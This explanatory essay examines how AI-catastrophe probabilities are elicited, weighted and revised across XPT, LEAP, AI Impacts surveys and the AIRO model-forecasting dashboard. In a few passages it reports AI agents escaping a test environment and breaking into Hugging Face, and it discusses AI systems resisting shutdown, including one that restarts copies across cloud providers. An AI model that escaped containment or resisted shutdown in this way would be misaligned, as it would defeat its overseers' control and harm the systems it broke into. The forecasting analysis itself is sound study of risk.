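The test doesn't show which change caused the drop, because the scale and the examples changed together and participants were considering the question for a second time. The examples clearly mattered, since when the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low.

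The scale may also matter. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". To express the same slight concern, a person would therefore have to pick a smaller probability on the "1 in X" scale than as a percentage. This fits the direction of the result, although it could hardly explain a factor of 600,000 alone.

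Asking for a percentage can also raise the answer, because people seldom use percentages for anything rarer than 1 in 100. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and gave a figure of about 15%.

The test mainly shows that the public's 2% is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. It does not show that 1 in 30 million is the better estimate. The institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview, so it is unknown whether the same is true of their estimates. In the discussion of XPT's results, one Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on these groups because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are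 used to working with probabilities.

A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. A thousandfold drop, for instance, would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI into about 1 in 260,000. Another reader proposed an experiment to separate the two causes. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, and another would get the "1 in X" scale with common examples, such as the roll of a die.

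Researchers can also test which format works better by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said that some formats did better than others in early results from a few hundred people, but he did not yet know whether the finding would hold. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research priorities.

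### The LEAP correction

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best matched the progress made.

Yarrow Bouchard objected in a 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom a forecaster expects to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of victory.

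A small calculation shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Take a panellist who believes there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid", and if it doesn't, 15% will do so anyway. The expected share is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

So a panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance could correctly answer 22.5%. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards panellists for giving the expected share. If it used absolute error, the same panellist should answer 15%, the most likely share.

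The institute chose this unusual question so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anybody can count the votes. One of LEAP's researchers initially defended reporting the result as a probability, provided the text said that the scenario was only the "best matching" of the three. Bouchard raised the vote-share objection on 20 November, and the institute had revised the report by 2 December. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say that progress was closest to the rapid scenario.

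The revision corrected the description, but it couldn't correct answers from people who had misread the question. One superforecaster admitted to doing so, and nobody knows how many others did. XPT's organisers had avoided this problem by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of other people's. The damage to LEAP is limited, since this was one of 18 questions in the report and the institute says its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. But anyone who used these percentages to weight LEAP's risk estimates for slow and rapid progress would be treating votes as probabilities.

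Bouchard first objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, which might lead respondents to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The LEAP researcher replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. To find out whether the scenarios influenced the answers, the institute would have to give another group a different set.

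### Methods for asking experts

Specialists in other fields have long used formal procedures to reduce such problems. In a working paper on existential risk assessment, Rowe and Beard recommend using expert elicitation more widely and stating how much confidence each estimate deserves. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* singles out conservation biologists for their innovations in structured elicitation.

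Anonymity in the Delphi method lets experts respond to an argument without knowing whether a famous professor or a junior colleague made it. Two related protocols handle discussion differently:

- In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their judgements privately and then discuss them with a facilitator. Together they settle on one probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.
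- In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts also begin privately and then compare reasons, but they make their final estimates alone and the organisers combine them mathematically. For a quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which discourages them from fixing on one number too early.

When a method has several rounds, the published figure depends on which round the organisers report. People usually cite XPT's final forecasts, but Karger also reported the initial, private ones. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

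Karger was reluctant to attribute the change to persuasion, since news during those months might also have reassured the experts. About half the experts left, which could have contributed too.

These protocols can make experts consider more arguments and reduce the influence of status, but they don't establish whose judgement is better. Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, tries to measure this by asking the experts test questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't.

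For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. With N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the analyst calculates

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large. The analyst approximates this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

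In an example where two experts each answer ten test questions, the first has one true value below the stated range, one above it and four in each of the two intervals inside it, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with three true values below the range, three above it and two in each interval inside it, and scores about 0.002. The first expert gets nearly all the weight unless the second's ranges are vastly narrower.

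### Does performance weighting help?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration with narrow ranges. Equal weighting did better on calibration alone. Cooke was evaluating his own method, so this evidence is encouraging but not independent.

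*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate. The paper analyses two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

The difficulty with AI catastrophe is finding suitable test questions. A volcanologist can answer questions about past eruptions that resemble the one under study, but there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. Questions about next year's AI benchmarks would test knowledge of AI progress, but most disagreement about risk seems to concern what happens after very capable systems exist. Questions about industrial accidents would test knowledge of a different subject.

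The institute's adversarial collaboration showed that near-term questions may help little. Its participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the concerned and sceptical groups closer together. By Karger's account, the groups were about 25 percentage points apart, and the best question they found was expected to close the gap by only about one point. Weights based on forecasters' accuracy on such questions would reflect a real skill, but probably not the one that separates the two groups.

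XPT's short-term results wouldn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 resolved questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute treats how short-run accuracy relates to medium-run accuracy as an open question.

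Testing the accuracy of very low probability forecasts takes an impractical number of questions. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether events that an expert gives a 0.1% chance actually happen 1% of the time. To rule out 1% with reasonable confidence, the analyst would need roughly 300 independent questions on which none of the events happened, since even at a 1% rate there is about a 5% chance of that result.

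Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill for tournaments whose questions won't resolve for many years, including how people behave while forecasting and how well they predict others' answers. These measures are available immediately, but someone still has to show that they identify people who are good at judging the danger from AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests that tournaments are more likely to reward people who quickly revise short-range beliefs than people with a vision of the distant future. That skill would help guide policy from year to year, but it gives less reason to trust the same people's figures for 2100.

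### People who don't answer

Weighting the answers can't recover the opinions of people who didn't respond. If fewer than half of those invited reply, their answers can't even set limits on the median for everyone invited, because the nonrespondents might all hold higher estimates, or all hold lower ones. Researchers have to assume that respondents and nonrespondents are similar, or find evidence that they are.

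For the 2017 survey, the AI Impacts researchers gathered information about non-respondents from academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They could then compare non-respondents with respondents on measures such as citation counts and years since starting a PhD. This can show whether senior researchers were less likely to reply, but it may not show whether worry about AI affected who replied, because worried and unworried researchers may have similar careers.

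Profession, at least, seems to make little difference to the forecasts in LEAP. Using LEAP's first three waves, which concerned AI progress, the institute made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. A different mix of these groups would probably not have changed the forecasts much, but the comparisons did not include people who declined to join.

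An audience survey at Harvard in March 2026 is an extreme case of self-selection. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and he and the moderator, Greg Kestin, analysed the results. Before the talk, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% on a similar question among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that self-selection probably explains part of the gap. Their question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey.

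A second question used the same wording as earlier polls, so phrasing can't explain why the results differed. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The answer format affected the Harvard figures too. Attendees chose among seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million was therefore counted as 2.5% in the average. After the talk, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both times did not change their answer.

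## How have the estimates been revised, and why?

When a published probability of AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 10%, readers naturally assume that the forecasters have become more worried. That is only one of five possible explanations:

- The forecasters have learned something about AI, or about how governments and companies handle it.
- Different people are answering. This probably accounts for much of the drop from 12% among XPT's AI experts to 5% among LEAP's.
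- The organisers have reworded the question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median was twice as high when the question named loss of control as the cause.
- The organisers have changed how they collect or combine the answers, for instance by publishing a mean instead of a median.
- Part of the period has passed. A forecast for the end of 2030 covers less time each time somebody makes it.

A change in how survey answers are analysed can change the published estimate, even when nobody has given a new answer. AI Impacts asks respondents when they expect various milestones in AI progress, and each answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answer and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Two analysts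 could therefore publish different dates from the same answers.

### A year in which nothing happens

In mid-2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, four and a half years later. If the risk is constant over that period, this is about 0.067% a year.

Suppose mid-2027 arrives with no catastrophe and no relevant news. Three and a half years remain, so the same expert should now say

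P = 1 − e^(−3.5h) ≈ 0.23%

An expert who repeats 0.3% has in effect raised the yearly rate by 29%, to about 0.086%, because the same probability now covers 3.5 years instead of 4.5. Repeating 0.3% in mid-2029, with a year and a half left, would imply three times the original rate. A journalist comparing the surveys would probably report that the experts had not changed their minds.

A year without a catastrophe should lower estimates for distant dates only slightly. The experts' 2% by 2050 should become 1.92%, and their 5% by 2100 should become 4.93%. Most people would round these back to 2% and 5%.

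An expert may have good reason to reject the constant rate. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger before 2031 lies in 2029 and 2030 should barely lower their estimate if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe is also very weak evidence that the danger is smaller than feared. Such a year has a probability of 99.93% if the yearly rate is 0.07%, and 99% if the rate is 1%, so it shifts the odds between those two rates by less than 1%.

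Between the Forecasting Research Institute's two panels, XPT and LEAP, the yearly rate implied by AI experts' forecasts rose by more than half, from about 0.043% to 0.067%. XPT's experts gave 0.35% by 2030 when the tournament closed in October 2022, and LEAP's gave 0.3%, but the XPT forecast covered just over eight years and LEAP's covers four and a half.

In 2022, superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at 0.01%. With no catastrophe by mid-2026 and less time remaining, that estimate should have fallen to about 0.005%, but LEAP's superforecasters gave 0.1%, roughly eighteen times that. Over the same years, the figure for 2100 barely rose. Superforecasters seem to expect some of the risk to come earlier without thinking the total for the century is much higher, which would make sense if the speed of AI progress had surprised them. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two groups are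 not the same people and few people can reliably tell 0.01% from 0.1%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Where they had published | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task |
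|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two AI conferences | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Two AI conferences | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Six conferences and journals | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Six conferences and journals | 10% | 2042 |

Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the dates and the 2024 results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Czech technology site smartmania.cz gives the same median in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers have kept almost all the questions identical across surveys so that they can measure change.

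The 2016 extinction figure is the hardest to compare with the others because researchers were estimating the chance that machines better than humans at everything would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as an example. AI Impacts later added a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment but kept the older question, and the median answer to the older one was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

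AI Impacts kept the same wording in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, but in 2023 it invited authors from six venues instead of two. ChatGPT was released during the fourteen months between the surveys. Researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 12 years earlier, yet the median probability they gave for extinction stayed at 5%. The general version of the extinction question has no deadline, so expecting these machines sooner doesn't automatically raise the answer, and the passing of time alone doesn't lower it. If the question asked about a catastrophe by 2050, an earlier arrival would raise the answer.

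The clearest comparison is between 2023 and 2024, because AI Impacts asked authors from the same six venues the same question in both years. The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median may overstate the shift, since many respondents choose round numbers.

The share of researchers who gave at least 10% is a better guide than the median to how much opinion moved. AI Impacts asked the extinction question in three versions, and across all of them 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 gave at least 10%. If the share had been 49%, the combined median would have been below 10%, and chance alone can move a share by two or three points in a sample of this size. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported a share of between 38% and 51% for the 2023 survey, depending on how they asked, so the increase was at most 13 points.

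Some of it could also come from who replied. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023. In 2024 about 10% replied (2,052 of 19,874), and 1,580 of them remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Suppose 45% of everyone invited would have given at least 10%. The survey would still show 51% if those people were about 27% more likely than the rest to reply. Response rates in these surveys can differ that much between groups, as in 2023, when women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate.

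AI Impacts has reasonable evidence that selection bias did not produce the 5% median in 2023. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. But these checks cover only 2023, and the lower response rate in 2024 makes it more likely that selection bias affected the two years differently.

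The mix of people on the panel may also be changing, even without a change in the rule for inviting them. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Other answers in the 2024 survey suggest a modest rise in concern. The share who would feel most optimistic if AI developed "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but across the whole sample, 34% preferred a faster pace and 34% a slower one.

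The change in the median is small compared with the disagreement among researchers. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything, citing quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the 2024 answers. At least a quarter of the researchers therefore put the chance at 1% or less, and about as many put it at 25% or more.

The delay in publication makes it easy to link the figure to events that happened after the survey. A smartmania.cz article reports the 10% alongside a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had answered the survey by the end of 2024, a year and a half before the attack, so it could not have influenced their estimates.

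In 2016 the researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 45 years, and by 2024 they expected it in 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the two forecasts, and the other 19 are a real revision. The forecast date for the automation of every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then to 2098. It is still 56 years later than the date for outperforming humans, and the organisers say the reason for such a large gap is unclear.

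### Months of argument

Months of debate in the XPT did little to narrow the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and eight times at the end. On a logarithmic scale, the gap shrank by about a sixth, and persuasion may not have caused even that.

Participants in XPT had many subjects to cover, so the institute followed it with the adversarial collaboration, which was only about AI and ran in April and May 2023. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

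| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The fall from 25% to 20% was partly a response to news. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which the institute took as moderate evidence that they had not misunderstood each other.

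One of the best near-term questions, or "cruxes", that the participants found was whether tests for dangerous abilities, such as those run by ARC Evals (now called METR), would show before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own outside a controlled environment, including by resisting attempts to shut them down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents.

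The institute used two imaginary participants to show what a fairly informative question looks like. Each has found a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes".

| | Estimate now | If "yes" (20% chance) | If "no" (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

At least half of the real participants in each group had a question that was about as informative as this one, or more so. The sceptic in the example would more than triple their estimate after a "yes", but it would still be far below the concerned participant's starting estimate. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new information.

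Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to say which side's expectations were better. The questions may also be hard to resolve. One reader of the results pointed out that "avoiding being deactivated" could describe an AI system that rents space from several cloud providers and restarts itself whenever one copy is deleted, or one that has to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents acted outside the environment meant to contain them, but this does not show that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

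The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% for severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. That is broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, many sceptics evidently thought AI could eventually do enormous damage but doubted that it would happen this century. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after a more intelligent species arrived.

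If the dispute is largely about speed, evidence that AI is progressing faster than the sceptics expected should change their estimates. Conditional forecasts are one way to measure in advance how much the estimates would change.

### Revisions announced in advance

When forecasters give a probability that assumes rapid AI progress, they are in effect also saying what they will believe if progress turns out to be rapid. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% for 2030, 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100 under slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress. The rapid-progress estimate for 2030 is about twelve times the slow-progress one.

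The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, so nobody will know for certain which one came true until the forecast for 2030 has itself expired. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 can serve as announced revisions. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2030, the remaining probability for 2050 is

(P₂₀₅₀ − P₂₀₃₀) / (1 − P₂₀₃₀)

and likewise for 2100.

| Median expert's forecast at the start of 2031 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
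|---|---|---|
| If progress was slow | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| If progress was rapid | 4.0% | 9.1% |

The institute could compare these figures with the same panel's estimates in 2031. The two need not match exactly, because progress may fall between the two scenarios and the panel will have five years of other news, for example about regulation or the safety of AI systems.

Experts can also revise gradually as one scenario comes to look more likely. Their forecast without any scenario should be an average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each. With only the slow and rapid scenarios, and a probability w of rapid progress, the forecasts for 2050 give

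2% = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 5%

so w is 25%. The forecasts for 2030 give 24% and those for 2100 give 38%. These are not the experts' actual probabilities of rapid progress, since LEAP also has a moderate scenario and medians don't have to average neatly. They do show roughly how much a piece of news should matter. An expert who went from a 25% chance of rapid progress to 50%, a dramatic change of view about AI, would raise the forecast for 2050 only from 2% to 3%. It is less surprising, then, that AI Impacts' extinction median stayed at 5% while the researchers' dates moved by more than a decade.

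Optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed in their written reasons that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some nevertheless expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. For these forecasters, a serious AI accident could be a reason to lower their estimate of the risk of a much larger one. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

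Panels can agree in advance on events that should prompt a new forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for government planners, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers make it harder to explain away an inconvenient development.

In one case, the conditions for a revision announced in advance were met almost at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several new capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

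The median respondent expected models to reach that level only after 2030. The researchers then measured how human virologists performed on the test and found that existing models had already reached that level. A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, while 1.5% adds up to about 14%.

Whether the experts should now estimate 1.5% depends partly on how they understood the condition attached to that figure. Those who tied it to the test result alone should have adopted it immediately, while those who imagined all the capabilities arriving together should have moved only part of the way until the others appeared. The experts also gave an estimate of 0.4%, assuming that AI companies adopt safeguards and that orders for synthetic DNA and RNA must be screened. A government that introduced both measures could therefore bring the estimate most of the way back down.

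Forecasters who have announced how they would revise an estimate if a condition were met should make that revision only if they learn nothing else. In practice they also learn when and how the condition was met, while their conditional forecast averages over all the ways that could happen. Experts who expected the virology result in the 2030s may have pictured an AI system of the 2030s, with many other abilities that would help someone start an epidemic. A model that passed the test years earlier might lack some of them, in which case the risk would be below 1.5%. But the early result also suggests that the experts had underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to put the risk higher.

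### Testing whether revisions are rational

A forecaster who expects to give a lower figure next month has a reason to lower it today. For a rational forecaster, the expected value of the next forecast is therefore the present one:

E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ

The imaginary concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration and the sceptic both follow this rule. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

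The fall from 0.3% to 0.23% in a year without a catastrophe is consistent with the rule, because nobody knows at the start of the year that the catastrophe won't happen. There is a 0.067% chance that it happens and the forecast rises to 100%, and a 99.933% chance that it doesn't and the forecast falls to 0.233%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.3%, the same as the original forecast.

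AI Impacts' dates for machines outperforming humans fit this reasoning less well. Without news, the median date should tend to move later, because researchers answering in 2024 no longer count the possibility that such machines arrived in 2020. Yet it moved earlier in all three later surveys. Anyone who expects it to move earlier again because of this pattern should arguably use an earlier date now. However, three moves are very few, and different people answered each time. Researchers may also have had several years of surprising news in a row, which can happen even to perfectly rational forecasters.

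The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a check on the size of revisions as well as their direction. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares:

M = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

A forecaster's uncertainty can be measured by p(1 − p), where p is the probability they give. It is largest at 50% and zero once they are sure either way. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This is because the expected change in p is zero, so the expected value of p² grows by the expected squared change, and the expected value of p − p² falls by the same amount. A forecaster whose movement is repeatedly larger than the fall in uncertainty is probably reacting to noise, while one whose movement is repeatedly smaller is probably too slow to change.

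Here are two invented forecasters who publish a probability of catastrophe each month.

| | Monthly forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5%, 8%, 4%, 9%, 5% | 0.0066 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 5%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 4% | 0.0003 | 0.0091 |

Forecaster A's changes are 3, 4, 5 and 4 percentage points. Their squares are 0.0009, 0.0016, 0.0025 and 0.0016, which add up to 0.0066. Yet A ends up back at 5%, exactly as uncertain as before. One such series proves nothing, because each month may have brought real news that later news happened to cancel. If A produced dozens of series like it, the better explanation would be that A overreacts to headlines and then forgets them. The pattern also fails the simpler test, because an observer could have predicted a fall after every rise.

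Forecaster B moved much less than the fall in uncertainty. Good forecasters of rare events usually do, so this need not be a sign of stubbornness. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 5% and the question resolves next month. There is a 95% chance that the forecast falls to zero, a movement of only 0.0025, and a 5% chance that it jumps to 100%, a movement of 0.9025. The average movement is 0.0475, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should. But most of that average comes from the outcome in which the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't happen, even a perfect forecaster will move far less than the fall in uncertainty.

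Because of this imbalance, a bad forecaster can go undetected. B could have made eight more changes of three points each, four up and four down, and movement would still have been less than the fall in uncertainty. The test can detect wild swings in estimates of AI catastrophe, but as long as no catastrophe happens, it will miss many small, pointless revisions.

The same arithmetic shows how little participants could learn from the cruxes. The imaginary concerned participant begins with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and learning the answer to the question is expected to reduce it by 0.0088, or about 5%. For the sceptic, the expected reduction is about 1.4%.

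It also explains why such questions do so little to bring opponents together. Each side expects its own forecast to stay the same on average, so if both agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between their forecasts stays the same too. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely its answers are. The institute's participants largely agreed about the next few years, so there were few questions of that kind to find.

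The test would work better on individuals' real forecasts than on published medians, because a median also moves when people join or leave the panel. It would also require many questions that resolve quickly, including some on which the unlikely outcome happened. Questions about AI benchmarks or cybercrime losses could meet this requirement, and the forecasts would at least show which panellists habitually overreact and which hardly react at all.

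## How do AI forecasters update a risk estimate every week?

Human panels rarely answer the same question twice, so it is hard to see how they respond to a particular piece of news. On the AIRO dashboard, AI models forecast the same catastrophes every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and its project page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describe the procedure:

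1. The institute ranks AI models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. It takes the four highest-scoring eligible models, with at most one from each model family.
2. Each model does its own research, choosing web searches and reading the pages it finds.
3. Each model submits its probabilities, along with a short rationale and the key sources it relied on.
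4. The institute publishes the four forecasts and their unweighted median. With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two.

The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so a "family" evidently covers only some of a company's models.

Alexander (2026) describes an example of such research in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked a system built by the company FutureSearch, which is separate from AIRO, whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, and the run cost $8. The written explanation divided the problem into steps that would all have to succeed, from developing a treatment to persuading people to use it for a mild illness.

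The institute argues that models can answer far more questions than people because they don't tire. AIRO's questions look ahead from six months to the rest of the century. They cover the death of a tenth of humanity, human disempowerment, and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. A smaller harm can reach a threshold through deaths or equivalent illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. The Delphi study's top level is one million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, so AIRO's financial threshold is much harder to reach relative to its death toll.

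### The forecasts of 10 September 2026

| Period | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Implied yearly risk from AI since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

Almost none of the risk the models estimate falls in the coming year. The yearly rate, calculated from the medians as for LEAP, rises about fourteenfold after the first 12 months, then doubles after 2030. LEAP's experts gave lower probabilities for all three later dates, and their medians imply a nearly constant rate.

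Nearly all the difference between the AIRO and LEAP estimates for 2050 concerns AI. LEAP's experts gave 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause and 2% for one caused by AI, leaving 2.2 percentage points for everything else. The AI models' figures leave 2.5 points. Subtracting medians from separate questions gives only a rough comparison, but the models' estimates seem to be close to the experts' for other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and about three times as high for AI.

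The four models' forecasts for 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Given that maximum and a median of 6%, the middle two forecasts must both have been at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore an outlier, and the only one below that of LEAP's median expert.

Harford's *Financial Times* column of 23 September put the AI figure at less than 5% by 2050, which conflicts with the institute's 6%. AIRO runs weekly, so the forecast may have fallen by then. But Harford's 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause exactly matches the 10 September figure, so his lower AI figure could also be a mistake. The 6% is safer to cite, with its date.

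### When a new model joins

AIRO's headline estimate can change because the institute has replaced a model, even if nothing has happened in the world and no model has revised its forecast. For example, if the middle two forecasts for 2050 were 5.5% and 6.5% (invented values consistent with the published median), replacing either model could move the median from 6%.

| Ensemble | Forecasts for 2050 | Median | Mean |
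|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% | 6% | 5.25% |
| A model at 7% replaces the lowest | 5.5%, 6.5%, 7%, 7.5% | 6.75% | 6.63% |
| A model at 1% replaces the highest | 1%, 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% | 3.5% | 3.63% |

The first replacement raises the headline estimate by an eighth. The second nearly halves it, because the median is now the average of two models' estimates that are far apart. Using the mean wouldn't solve the problem, because it changes more than the median in one case and less in the other.

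Models will be replaced often because the selection rule favours the newest and most capable ones, and when a company releases a better model in the same family, it replaces its predecessor. The effects of good and bad news might cancel out over several months, but if newer models tended to give higher probabilities, the headline estimate would rise steadily and the danger would appear to be growing.

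The passage of time alone should hardly change the forecast. If the coming year passes without a catastrophe or news, the probability for 2030 should fall only from 0.47% to about 0.46%. A visible weekly change must therefore come from news, a change of models, or noise. A model that repeats its research may find different pages and give a different number. The institute could measure this noise by running each model twice on the same day.

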